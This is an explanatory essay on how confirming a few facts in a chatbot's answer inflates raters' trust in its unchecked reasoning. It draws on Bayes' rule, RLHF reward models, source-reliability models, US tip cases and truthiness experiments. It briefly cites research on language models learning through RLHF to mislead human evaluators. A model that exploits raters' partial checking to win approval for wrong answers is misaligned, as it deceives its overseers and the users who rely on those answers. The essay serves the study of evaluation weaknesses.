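# How verified details inflate evaluators' trust in an entire answer

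## What it means to check part of an answer

Partial verification means judging a whole text after confirming only some of its claims. A date or percentage takes seconds to look up, but the reasoning that connects such facts to a conclusion takes longer to examine and often requires training. A reader who finds the dates and percentages correct may then trust the reasoning without examining it, which is sometimes justified and sometimes not. This now matters in practice because companies that build AI systems pay people, known as raters, to judge the systems' answers, and use those judgments to train and evaluate the systems.

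### A screening test

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how worried to be about a positive result in a routine screening. The chatbot replies that 1% of people have the disease, that the test detects 90% of cases, that it gives a false positive in 9% of healthy people, and that regulators approved it in 2014. It concludes that a person who tests positive has a 90% chance of being ill. A rater with web search but no statistical training looks up the four facts, finds each on a reliable page, and marks the answer as accurate. No page she finds gives the chance of illness after a positive result.

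Every lookup succeeded, and the conclusion is wrong by a factor of about ten. The right figure comes from Bayes' rule, which combines how common the disease is with how the test behaves in ill and in healthy people:

P(ill, given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891) ≈ 9%

Of every 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those 10 test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive, so only 9 of the roughly 98 people who test positive are ill. The chatbot confused the share of ill people who test positive (9 in 10) with the share of people who test positive who are ill (9 in 98).

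Three of the four confirmed facts are the inputs to this calculation, so the rater could use them to reject the conclusion they appear to support. But she can't tell from the wording that the conclusion is wrong, because it would be roughly right if half of the people tested were ill: a positive result would then mean a 91% chance of illness. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a real case in which the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the infection is. Germany's public health institute calculated the chance that someone with a positive rapid coronavirus test was infected, assuming that the test detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 98% of uninfected people. The chance was 2% if 5 in every 10,000 people were infected and about 82% if 1,000 in every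 10,000 were.

The disease and approval date in the example are invented, but the three percentages are the ones Gigerenzer (2011) gives for breast cancer screening in *What are natural frequencies?* He gave the problem to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent of them answered that a woman with a positive mammogram had an 80% to 90% chance of cancer, and 19% answered 1%. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students, and 65% to 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, though a group of 30 is too small to rule out a modest advantage. Patients tend to make the same assumption, and *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* notes that many overestimate their risk of disease as a result.

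How easily a reader can check numbers depends a good deal on their format. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested 577 final-year medical students. Before any training, about a third solved a problem about poisonous mushrooms stated in percentages, while 68% solved a problem about choir members stated in counts of people. The problems also differed in content, but the result fits a larger literature in which counts help. The chatbot's mistake would have been easier to catch if it had given the screening figures as counts.

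This is only related evidence, because the experimenters gave participants the figures and asked for a number, and nobody looked anything up. The studies show that a rater could easily miss the error, but not whether her four successful lookups made her more likely to miss it.

### Specific, checkable and verified details

A detail can be merely specific, checkable, or verified, and these are easy to confuse. A merely specific detail is vivid and exact, but nobody can look it up. For example, the chatbot could have added that a doctor in a small-town practice once saw three false alarms in a single week. A checkable detail is a concrete claim that someone without expertise could confirm or refute by looking it up. The approval year is checkable even if it is wrong or nobody has looked it up. A verified detail is a checkable detail that the evaluator has looked up and found correct.

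A claim's wording determines whether it is specific, but whether it is checkable also depends on what records exist about its subject. A claim is verified only when a particular person confirms it at a particular time, so the approval year may be verified for one rater and merely checkable for a colleague who read the same sentence without looking it up. The colleague may still feel reassured, thinking that nobody would state a year so plainly if a search could show it was false. That is an inference about the writer's incentives, and it is weaker evidence than having seen the year on a regulator's page.

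*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and support its answers with quoted passages. The researchers considered independent research difficult and subjective, so they wanted raters to be able to judge factual accuracy without it. They observed that judging the accuracy of an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Quoted passages let people check many claims they could not have traced alone, but a claim remains unverified until a rater reads the passage and compares the two. Even then, a passage that confirms the 90% detection rate would add no support for the screening answer's conclusion.

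The unchecked remainder is everything in the answer that the evaluator has not confirmed. It can include facts she skipped, but its most important part is usually the reasoning from the facts to the conclusion. In the screening example, the remainder is a single inference and the figure it produces. The rater has checked four of the five claims, but none of those four answers the user's question about the chance of being ill.

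### Carry-over and inflation

After four successful lookups, the rater may well be more willing to accept the fifth claim, the answer's conclusion. Carry-over is this increase in acceptance of an answer's unchecked claims after its other claims are confirmed. If she would have given the conclusion a 50% chance of being right before any lookup and gives it an 80% chance afterwards, the carry-over is 30 percentage points.

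Carry-over is not in itself an error. Writers who take care over one fact often take care over the next, and a writer who makes things up will sooner or later state something that a search contradicts. A rater who allowed no carry-over at all would have to treat an answer with four correct facts as no more trustworthy than an answer with four false ones, which would be perverse. The difficulty is one of amount. If the four confirmations justified a rise only from 50% to 60%, then 10 of her 30 points were warranted and the other 20 were not. Inflation is that second portion, the part of the carry-over that exceeds what the confirmed claims justify. (The warranted portion depends on how much more often sound answers pass such lookups than unsound ones do.)

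Trust is therefore inflated when it rises more than the evidence supports, whether or not the conclusion is true. A rater can raise her confidence by the right amount and still accept something false, because good evidence sometimes misleads. She can also inflate her trust in a true conclusion. If the chatbot had correctly written 9%, and she had become nearly certain because the approval year was right, her trust would still have been inflated, but harmlessly. Counting how many wrong answers raters approve therefore does not measure inflation.

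Measuring the carry-over requires two groups of people to judge the same conclusion in the same answer, one after seeing the surrounding facts confirmed and the other with nothing confirmed. If both groups accepted the 90% figure equally often, there would be no carry-over, and people would be accepting the figure because they found it plausible in itself. The screening example shows why this possibility needs ruling out, since a majority of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists arrived at roughly that figure without a chatbot or any lookups. A rater who approves the answer may therefore share a common misconception, and an observer can't tell from her approval alone whether that or the confirmed facts led her to accept it.

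### From a rating to a trained model

Raters' judgments enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a three-step process. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. Next, they ask people to compare answers and use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well. Nakano and colleagues fitted their reward model to about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B was 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). This gives 50% for equal scores and about 73% when A scores one point higher. If a rater prefers the screening answer with the wrong 90% to a rival answer with the correct 9%,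 that comparison shifts the scores toward the wrong answer, and the language model then trains on those scores.

Such a comparison doesn't record how the rater reached a verdict. Nakano and colleagues' interface let raters add further annotations, but training used only the final verdict (better, worse or equally good overall). The reward model is therefore trained the same way on a verdict based on a full check as on one based on four lookups and a guess.

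Human ratings are no longer the only source of feedback. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training with "verifiable rewards", where the reward comes from an automatic check of the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists the preferences of a language model judge as a source of feedback, but cautions that a reward model may inherit the judge's biases. A developer who had the correct answer to the screening question could grade the chatbot's figure without a rater. Most users' questions come without an answer key, so a person or a model has to judge the responses.

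Limited time is one reason raters check only part of what they judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this in a pilot study for an experiment in which students of computer science and electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had to decide whether a program was correct. The students could write test cases and run the program on them. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers. The benchmark that supplied the problems has an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people without a time limit. In the main experiment, the evaluators had ten minutes per program, and in a parallel task they had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). This is direct evidence that competent people with the right tools check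 only partially, though the number of tests does not show how passing them affected the students' trust in the rest of the program.

Commercial raters can have even less time. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, relaying interviews by Insider, reported that Google's raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Some said they ended up guessing on technical subjects, and one described a 60-second task that would need three hours of research. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators in a hurry may rely on rules of thumb or surface features, and they tend to judge an answer with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever aspect stands out. It is hard to establish how common such conditions are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines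 the working conditions of data labourers, says that direct evidence about the people who rank answers for RLHF remains limited.

The other reason is a lack of expertise, which more time does not easily fix. In December 2024 Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. Under earlier guidelines, they were to skip tasks for which they lacked critical expertise. Under the new ones, they were reportedly not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the field. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. A rater who followed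 the new guidelines on the screening answer would confirm the four facts, note that she had no training in statistics, and still enter a rating.

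## When a confirmed detail is good evidence for the rest

A rater who confirms four facts in an answer and then accepts its conclusion is relying, perhaps without noticing, on a short argument:

1. These details are right.
2. A source that is right about some things is probably right about others.
3. So the rest of the answer is probably right.

The lookups establish premise 1 if the reference pages are correct. Premise 2 is a reasonable generalisation, so some carry-over is justified. Hahn, Harris and Corner note in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments leave out the source's reliability, although it seems plainly relevant to an argument's strength. But the word "others" is too broad. A pharmacist who is right about doses is probably right about side effects too, but a customer can't infer that she knows how to repair a boiler. Premise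 2 supports the conclusion only to the extent that getting the details right and getting the rest right depend on the same abilities or care.

### What four lookups are worth

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Call an answer's reasoning sound if its conclusion follows from its facts, and flawed otherwise. Then:

odds of sound reasoning after the lookups = odds before × P(details right if sound) / P(details right if flawed)

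Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 60% chance means odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the reasoning is sound than if it is flawed. If the details would be right equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1 and confirming them should not change the odds.

Suppose a rater gives the reasoning a 60% chance of being sound and then confirms four details. If the details are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Conditional independence here means that among answers with sound reasoning, one correct detail doesn't make the next more likely to be correct, and the same is true among answers with flawed reasoning.

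If the chatbot is good at retrieving facts, each detail might be right 98% of the time when the reasoning is sound and 95% of the time when it is flawed:

1.5 × (0.98 / 0.95)⁴ ≈ 1.5 × 1.13 ≈ 1.70, which is a chance of about 63%

If bad reasoning tends to come with invented facts, each detail might be right 98% of the time with sound reasoning but only 60% of the time with flawed reasoning:

1.5 × (0.98 / 0.60)⁴ ≈ 1.5 × 7.12 ≈ 10.7, which is a chance of about 91%

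The rater does the same work and gets the same results in both cases, but a flawed answer would pass her checks more often with the good retriever. She would need about 63 confirmed details from the retriever to be as confident as she could be after four from the chatbot that invents things. If her confidence still rose to 91% after four details from the retriever, her carry-over would be 31 percentage points, and about 28 of those would be inflation.

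Facts that a chatbot would get right even if it reasoned badly are therefore weak evidence about its reasoning. In the screening example, a chatbot can copy the detection rate from a web page whether or not it understands what a positive result means. Confirming that rate tests whether the chatbot can find and copy a figure, but the conclusion depends on whether it can combine figures.

Confirmed facts can also be direct evidence for or against a conclusion, no matter who states them. This evidence can even conflict with what the facts suggest about the source's reliability. For example, the confirmed screening percentages are mild evidence that the chatbot is careful, but they also refute its conclusion.

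The independence assumption also often fails. If all four facts come from one encyclopedia entry, a chatbot that copied one correctly probably copied the others correctly too. In the extreme case, the four confirmations are no stronger evidence than one, so the rater's 60% should rise only to about 71%, even with the chatbot that invents things.

These figures are invented, and a real rater would have difficulty replacing them with real ones. She can see that the details are right, but not how often this chatbot gets details right when its reasoning is wrong. To find that out, someone would have to check both the facts and the reasoning in many of its answers.

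### Learning how reliable a source is

Philosophers and psychologists have built formal models of how a listener should estimate a source's reliability without such a count. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two strategies. In outcome-based updating, the listener compares a source's reports with what later turns out to be true, as a clinic can compare pregnancy test results with actual pregnancies. In belief-based updating, the listener compares the reports with what she already believes. The paper gives the example of a speaker who says that the Earth is flat. The listener should then consider a flat Earth very slightly more probable and the speaker less reliable.

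When a rater looks up a claim, she is using the outcome-based strategy, because she compares the claim with a record she treats as settled. She has no such record for the conclusion. If she trusts the chatbot more because the conclusion seems plausible to her, she is using the belief-based strategy.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed one of the standard models in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In its basic form, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which affirms a claim with a fixed probability *a* whether or not the claim is true. Let *r* be the listener's probability that the source is reliable. When the source affirms something that the listener knows to be true, her new value is:

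new *r* = *r* / (*r* + *a*(1 − *r*))

With *r* and *a* both at 50%, one confirmed report raises *r* to 67%, and four raise it to 94%. When the listener hasn't confirmed the claim but gives it a probability *h*, the formula becomes:

new *r* = *rh* / (*rh* + *a*(1 − *r*))

Her trust then rises only if *h*, the probability she already gave the claim, is greater than *a*, the probability that a randomiser would affirm it. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their beliefs about a hypothesis and its sources together, and reported support for this model.

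This model uses a single *r* for everything the source reports, so premise 2 is built in. A source that proves reliable about dates is automatically treated as reliable about statistics. That simplification is fair for a thermometer or a witness describing one event, but poor for an answer whose facts come from a search engine and whose inferences don't. The model could give facts and reasoning separate reliabilities, but the listener would then need to know how strongly the two are correlated, which is the quantity the rater was missing.

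Erik Olsson's model allows degrees of reliability, from 0 for a source that is always wrong to 1 for a source that is always right. The listener spreads her belief over this whole range. If *T* is her average estimate and *P* is her belief in a claim, then hearing the source affirm the claim changes *P* to:

*TP* / (*TP* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *P*))

She also weights each possible reliability *x* by the probability that a source of that reliability would have made the report, *xP* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *P*). Von Sydow and colleagues start their agents with an average trust of 67%. By these equations, a report that the listener has confirmed raises that average to 75%, and a report that she has not checked but believes with 90% confidence raises it almost as much, to 74%.

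It can be rational for a listener to trust a source more when it agrees with something she already believes, because a belief she holds with 90% confidence ought to be true nine times in ten. But when this happens repeatedly, it can reinforce an early mistake. Higher trust makes her believe the source's next claim more readily, and her agreement with that claim raises her trust again.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to compare strategies for estimating the quality of evidence. In the runs that von Sydow and colleagues summarise, simulated agents received ten pieces of evidence from a source of unknown reliability. Some updated their trust by Olsson's rule and others kept it fixed at 66%. The two groups' final beliefs were about equally accurate, though the updaters did slightly worse when the source was much better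 than chance. Neither group formed accurate beliefs when the source was usually wrong. Updating somewhat helped agents who knew in advance how often such hypotheses were true, but large errors remained over much of the range.

Von Sydow and colleagues call the earlier results "disastrous" and then looked for more encouraging ones in networks of 50 agents over 50 rounds. Among agents who exchanged views, those who updated their trust approached the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed trust later overtook them when sources were right 66% of the time. Some of the updating networks had split into stable camps, in which agents took contrary reports as a sign that the source was unreliable, or even as support for their own side. These agents had no motive to protect a belief, so the split came from the updating rule. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson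 and Gebharter reach a related result with a Bayesian model, in which agents can polarise merely because they start with different views of how reliable their sources are.

Researchers dispute whether such a strategy is rational. When Olsson's rule is applied one report at a time, the order of the evidence matters. An agent with fixed trust who hears one report for a claim and one against it returns to her starting point, while an agent who updates her trust generally does not. Von Sydow and colleagues therefore describe these updating agents as naive Bayesians and treat the rule as a heuristic whose merits have to be established through simulations. An ideal reasoner would weigh all the reports together, so their order would not matter. People may well use the heuristic anyway, and von Sydow and colleagues cite *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*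 (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that they do.

None of this work measures how much confirmed details inflate raters' trust. It does suggest that the argument from confirmed details is safest where it rests on actual outcomes, and that a listener can't make up for missing outcomes by looking at how well a source agrees with her.

### Anonymous tips

American courts have had to decide how far premise 2 applies, because police often receive tips in which they can confirm the innocent details but not the crime. A search warrant requires probable cause, which the Supreme Court describes as a fair probability that officers will find contraband or evidence in a particular place. In *Draper v. United States* (1959), a paid informant told federal officers that a man would arrive in Denver by train from Chicago with heroin, and described his clothes and his fast walk. The officers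 saw a man with those clothes and that walk get off the train. The Court held that because they had verified every other detail, they had reasonable grounds to believe he was carrying the heroin.

Ten years later Justice Byron White questioned that inference in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Spinelli v. United States* (1969). He noted that nobody would arrest a man merely for leaving that train in those clothes with a brisk walk. Because the nine verified facts were not themselves evidence of heroin, they could support the tenth only by showing that the informant was reliable, and White doubted they showed enough. He imagined an informant who reports gambling equipment in Apartment 607 and then accurately describes Apartment 201, which hardly makes him more believable about 607. White thought little would change even if the details concerned the right apartment. If an informant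 says a locked safe contains narcotics, and the building's manager confirms everything about the safe except its contents, the informant may still have heard about the safe from someone else and guessed what was inside.

White was more favourable to the tip against Spinelli himself. An informant had accused Spinelli of taking bets over two telephones and had given their numbers. The FBI traced both numbers to an apartment that Spinelli visited regularly. Bookmakers need several telephones, so the confirmed detail was evidence for the accusation as well as for the informant's accuracy.

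In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court quoted White's summary of the argument he had doubted and endorsed that argument. In May 1978 someone wrote anonymously to the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, accusing Sue and Lance Gates of selling drugs. The writer said that Sue would drive to Florida on 3 May, leave the car to be loaded with drugs and fly home, and that Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it back. The writer also said the couple had more than $100,000 worth of drugs in their basement. A detective learned that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents saw Lance arrive, go to a motel room registered to Susan Gates, and drive north the next morning with a woman. Based on that information, a judge issued a warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car and more in the house.

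The majority agreed that the letter alone would not have justified a search, since nothing in it showed that the writer was honest or well informed. It gave two reasons why the detective's work changed this. The first was premise 2, that an informant who is "right about some things" is "more probably right about other facts", so corroboration had made it less likely that the writer was reckless or lying. The second was that the writer had predicted the Gateses' travel plans, which probably came from them or from someone they trusted. A person that close to them could plausibly know about the drugs too.

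The dissenters attacked both reasons. Justice Brennan argued that being right about most things may suggest that an informant is credible, but not that he got his information reliably. Justice Stevens pointed out that one prediction was wrong, because Sue was driving north with her husband instead of flying home. The predicted itinerary always kept one of them in Bloomingdale, which fitted the story that valuable drugs were in the basement, but the actual one left the house empty. The actual trip also looked less suspicious, since Stevens supposed that dozens of innocent people every year fly to Florida, meet a waiting spouse and drive away together. He suspected that knowing what the search had found partly influenced the majority's view of the warrant.

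Seven years later the U.S. Supreme Court restated premise 2 in *Alabama v. White* (1990), in an opinion by Justice White. An anonymous caller had told police in Montgomery that the defendant, Vanessa White, would leave a certain apartment building at a particular time in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken right taillight, and drive to Dobey's Motel with about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers found the car, watched her get into it empty-handed, and followed her for four miles along the most direct route to the motel. They stopped her just before she reached it. A brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, a less demanding standard than probable cause.

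In what he called a close case, Justice White gave no special weight to the station wagon, because anyone who had seen it outside the building could have described it. He gave more weight to the woman's departure and route. The general public could not have known that she was about to leave for that motel, so a caller who predicted it probably had inside information and might well know about her illegal activities too.

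In dissent, Stevens observed that neighbours often know when a commuter leaves and where he is going without knowing what is in his briefcase. Anyone who knew Vanessa White well enough to play a prank on her or hold a grudge against her could have made the same prediction. White might have worked at the motel, and for all the record showed, the caller could have been another police officer acting on a hunch. The search only partly supported the tip. Officers found marijuana in the attaché case and three milligrams of cocaine, far less than an ounce, in her purse.

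The U.S. Supreme Court set a limit in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller told Miami police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three Black males there, searched the one in a plaid shirt, who was 15, and found a gun. The Court held unanimously that the search was unlawful and that the officers' grounds had to be judged by what they knew before it. The caller's accurate description helped them identify the person he meant to accuse, but it did not show that the caller knew about a hidden weapon. Nor had the caller made any predictions that police could have used to test his knowledge. The Court refused to make an exception for guns, though it left open whether a report of something as dangerous as a bomb might justify a search without any showing of reliability. The greater danger may be a reason to act on weaker evidence,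 but the report would be no more reliable.

Likelihood ratios explain why predictions counted for more than clothes, and also why Stevens still had a point. Suppose that 100 anonymous callers each accuse somebody of carrying drugs. Forty are strangers who have made it up, 30 know the person's routine but have invented the drugs, and 30 know about both. All of them can describe a shirt that is visible from the street, so confirming the shirt leaves the accusation with a 30% chance of being true. Now suppose that the strangers predict a journey correctly 5% of the time, and everyone else does so 90% of the time. After a correct prediction, the expected remainder is 2 strangers, 27 acquaintances who invented the drugs and 27 callers who know about them, and the chance that the accusation is true rises to 48%. Further correct predictions would eliminate the last strangers, but could never push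 it above 50%, because a malicious acquaintance predicts journeys as well as an honest one. (Confessions that contain true details of a crime raise the same question of who else could have known them.)

By confirming enough of a chatbot's facts, a rater can rule out that it makes them up. But if two chatbots retrieve facts equally well and only one reasons well, no number of confirmed facts will show the rater which one it is.

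The cases are only related evidence, and relying on a corroborated tip is easier to justify for police than relying on a confirmed detail is for raters. Probable cause and reasonable suspicion are modest standards because officers act on a tip to find out whether it is true, whereas a rater's verdict usually ends the inquiry. The cases also cannot show how often corroborated tips are false, because each was a dispute over a search that had found something.

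### One error against one success

Courts have a much older maxim for the opposite situation, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". In *Emerson v. Riley* (1914), Justice Robb of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit quoted a strong version from an earlier decision, under which courts are bound to apply the maxim to a witness who has wilfully testified falsely on some point. The Illinois Supreme Court had taken a milder view in 1871, holding that jurors should be charitable about an honest mistake but may reject the uncorroborated testimony of someone who has deliberately lied about a material fact. In *Parsons v. Huff* (1856), a Maine court objected to any fixed rule because it would settle whether testimony was trustworthy before anyone had heard it.

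Bovens and Hartmann's basic model gives the strictest version of the maxim. In that model a reliable source never errs, so one confirmed error proves that the source reports at random and that its other reports carry no information. The effect of an error is less severe in Olsson's model. From an average trust of 67%, one confirmed success raises trust to 75% and one confirmed error lowers it to 50%, so an error still changes trust more than a success does.

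Whether an error should count for more than a correct detail depends on how surprising the error is. The good retriever's details are right 98% of the time when its reasoning is sound and 95% when it is flawed. A correct detail therefore multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by 1.03, while a wrong one multiplies them by 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4. The rater would need about 30 more correct details to offset one error. If she started with a 60% estimate that the reasoning was sound, finding three details right and one wrong should lower it to about 40%, whereas four right would have raised it only to 63%. An error lowers the odds even more for the chatbot whose details are right only 60% of the time when its reasoning is flawed, but each correct detail also raises them more, so about six offset an error.

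With difficult predictions, unlike easy ones, a correct answer shifts the odds more than a wrong one. If an informed caller predicts someone's journey correctly half of the time and an uninformed one 2% of the time, a correct prediction multiplies the odds that the caller is informed by 25, while a wrong one only halves them. This answers Stevens's complaint about Sue Gates's flight home, since a correspondent who got most of an unusual itinerary right could be well informed despite one miss. It doesn't answer his narrower point that the miss undermined the claim about the basement.

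The maxim also assumes that one source produced all the claims. The blog post *A crank's favorite gambit* (Respectful Insolence, 2006) accepts it as useful for judging a witness in court but objects to applying it to scientific and historical evidence. Holocaust deniers, for instance, look for a single piece of testimony or data that doesn't fit and treat it as grounds for rejecting the rest. An eyewitness's error is a reason to trust that eyewitness less, but it has little bearing on a record that many people compiled independently.

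The distinction between honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods roughly applies to rating a chatbot's answers, even if nobody thinks the chatbot has a motive. If the approval year in the screening answer were off by one, the most likely explanation would be a copying error, which would give the rater little reason to doubt the statistics. But if the false-positive rate appeared on no page, that would suggest the chatbot had invented it. The rater would then have reason to doubt the conclusion and every figure she had not yet looked up.

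## Truthiness and processing fluency

The screening test's approval date of 2014 has no bearing on whether a person who tests positive is ill. The date is nonprobative information, meaning it is related to the claim but is not evidence for or against it. Psychologists have found that such information can still make a claim seem truer. They call the resulting feeling truthiness, a word they took from the comedian Stephen Colbert, who used it for truth that comes from the gut instead of from books.

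The leading explanation relies on processing fluency, which is the ease with which someone reads, recognises or imagines a piece of information. Suppose a reader comes across the claim that the liquid metal in a thermometer is magnesium, and doesn't know whether it is. She searches her memory for related thoughts and images, and a photograph of a thermometer next to the claim helps them come to mind. In everyday life, true statements are often easy to process because they fit what people already know and because people have heard them before. She therefore takes the ease as a sign of truth, without noticing that it came from the photograph. (The metal is mercury.)

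### Photographs and descriptions

Newman, Garry and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (2012). In two of them, 92 students in New Zealand and 48 in Canada saw the names of about 80 celebrities, half of them with a photograph of the person at work, such as John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, at a podium. The students had to decide quickly whether a claim was true of each name. For half of the students the claim was "This famous person is alive", and for the other half it was "This famous person is dead".

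The same photographs made students more inclined to answer "true" whether the claim was that the person was alive or that the person was dead. This ruled out the simple explanation that a photograph of, say, a man giving a speech just suggests that he is alive, which should have made students agree more with "alive" and less with "dead". The effect was clear for unfamiliar names but not statistically significant for familiar ones.

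In another experiment, with 54 Canadian students, some participants saw short descriptions instead of photographs. The description of Key would have read "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions had about the same effect as the photographs, so the effect can't depend entirely on people's trust in photographs as records of real events. This result is the most relevant to written answers, which contain many details that help a reader picture the subject but don't support the conclusion.

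In the remaining experiment, 70 students in New Zealand judged trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. A photograph of the claim's subject, such as macadamia nuts, made the claim seem truer, again mainly when the claim was difficult.

Newman and colleagues reported effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in responses that a factor explains, excluding variation due to other factors. It was 0.05 and 0.19 in the two celebrity experiments with photographs, 0.17 in the experiment that included descriptions, and 0.09 for trivia. The wide range is unsurprising with such small samples, and later experiments with larger samples mostly found small effects.

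### Ease or apparent evidence

A photograph might also raise belief because people mistake it for evidence. Someone who sees a photograph of a bowl of macadamia nuts may decide that they resemble peaches and conclude that the two are related. In 2012 Newman and her co-authors suggested that related material helps people produce "pseudoevidence" of this sort. In 2015 Newman, Garry and colleagues explained in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* that they used the word broadly, to cover both a feeling of easy processing and a deliberate search of the photograph for supporting details. Both could operate at once, so the dispute is about how much each contributes.

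Their experiments used unrelated photographs to test whether people search photographs for evidence or judge a claim by how easy it is to process. A picture of a lizard offers no evidence about thermometers, so it should not affect belief in a claim about them if people are searching for evidence. If people rely on ease, they should believe the claim less, because the unrelated picture should make it harder to process.

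In four experiments, each participant saw some claims with related photographs, some with unrelated photographs and some with none. Related photographs raised belief, while unrelated ones had no reliable effect. In two further experiments, some participants saw only claims with unrelated photographs or no photograph, and they believed the ones with photographs less. This drop supports the fluency explanation. Newman and colleagues were puzzled that unrelated photographs had not lowered belief in the first four experiments. They suggested that people who had seen some related photographs started to find connections in the unrelated ones too, such as a lizard being long and thin like a thermometer.

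Zhang, Newman and Schwarz used comparisons as a sharper test in *When photos backfire* (2021). They asked 603 people in one experiment and 597 in another to judge predictions such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Roses". If people treat any related photograph as evidence, a picture of either shrimp or roses should raise belief in the prediction. But earlier research suggests that people begin a comparison by thinking about its grammatical subject, so a picture of shrimp should make this sentence easier to process and a picture of roses should make it harder.

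In the first experiment, participants accepted 53.1% of predictions shown without a photograph, 57.7% of those shown with a photograph of the subject of the comparison, and 47.7% of those shown with a photograph of the other item. The second experiment found a similar pattern with smaller differences (51.7%, 55.8% and 49.5%), although the drop with a photograph of the other item was not significant overall. The effect also depended on how easily people could imagine the items. In the first experiment, a photograph of the subject raised acceptance from 52.6% to 61.5% when the items were obscure, but made almost no difference when they were familiar.

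These results favour fluency as an explanation over the idea that people treat any related photograph as evidence. A photograph might instead make an item seem important, and therefore more likely to have gone up in price. Zhang and colleagues answer that this would not explain why the effect depended on how easy the items were to imagine. Their answer is good, but they inferred that ease from the materials and did not measure it. Derksen (2019) had already pointed out in *Truthiness and Law* that no truthiness study had measured fluency independently.

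The two explanations suggest different remedies. If raters mistake the approval year for support, telling them that it is irrelevant to the conclusion might help. That might not work if the year merely makes the test easier to think about, because a rater could know that the year is irrelevant and still find the answer more convincing.

It is also unclear whether written details have this effect in longer accounts. Derksen asked participants to rate, from 1 to 8, how much they believed witnesses in short descriptions of alleged crimes. Related photographs raised the average rating slightly, from 5.26 to 5.34 among 206 people and from 5.47 to 5.56 among another 200. In the second group, some descriptions also included irrelevant written details, such as the witness taking the bus because her car had broken down. Those details made no difference (the average was 5.52 with them and 5.51 without).

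Derksen's result is compatible with the 2012 result for written descriptions because the tasks differed. The celebrity descriptions were a few words about the person named in the claim, while Derksen's details were extra sentences about the witness's day. But Derksen's result does suggest that not every added detail makes a text more credible.

### When every claim looks alike

The effect disappeared in the 2015 paper's last two experiments, with 301 people each, when every participant saw only one kind of presentation: all the claims had related photographs, all had unrelated ones, or none had any. Belief did not differ reliably between the groups.

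Derksen cautions that no experiment with separate groups had been large enough to detect a small effect, but their pooled results rule out an effect as large as the one found when participants saw claims both with and without photographs. In that earlier design, related photographs made a difference of about 0.16 on the researchers' measure of bias toward answering "true". With separate groups, the estimated difference was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.07).

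One explanation is that people respond to ease of processing only when it differs from what they expect. A claim with a photograph seems easy to process after several without one, but if every claim has a photograph, none seems unusually easy. Newman and colleagues also suggest that people may notice photographs as a possible cue only when just some of the claims have them.

The truthiness effect appeared when participants saw more than one kind of presentation, as raters can when they compare two answers. If one answer describes the screening test vividly and the other gives only a conclusion, the detailed one may be easier to process by contrast and so seem truer. If both are equally detailed, neither should gain an advantage from being easier to process. Raters who score answers one at a time may also be affected, because participants in the truthiness experiments also saw claims one at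 a time and could compare each with earlier ones. Someone who uses a single chatbot and always gets answers with about the same amount of detail is more like a participant who saw only one kind of presentation.

This is an extrapolation, since no participant in these experiments was asked to compare two answers. The claims were also no longer than a sentence, and participants in most of the experiments were told to respond quickly. A rater with a minute per task may work similarly, but one with half an hour has time to find better reasons for a verdict.

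### Claims people have seen before

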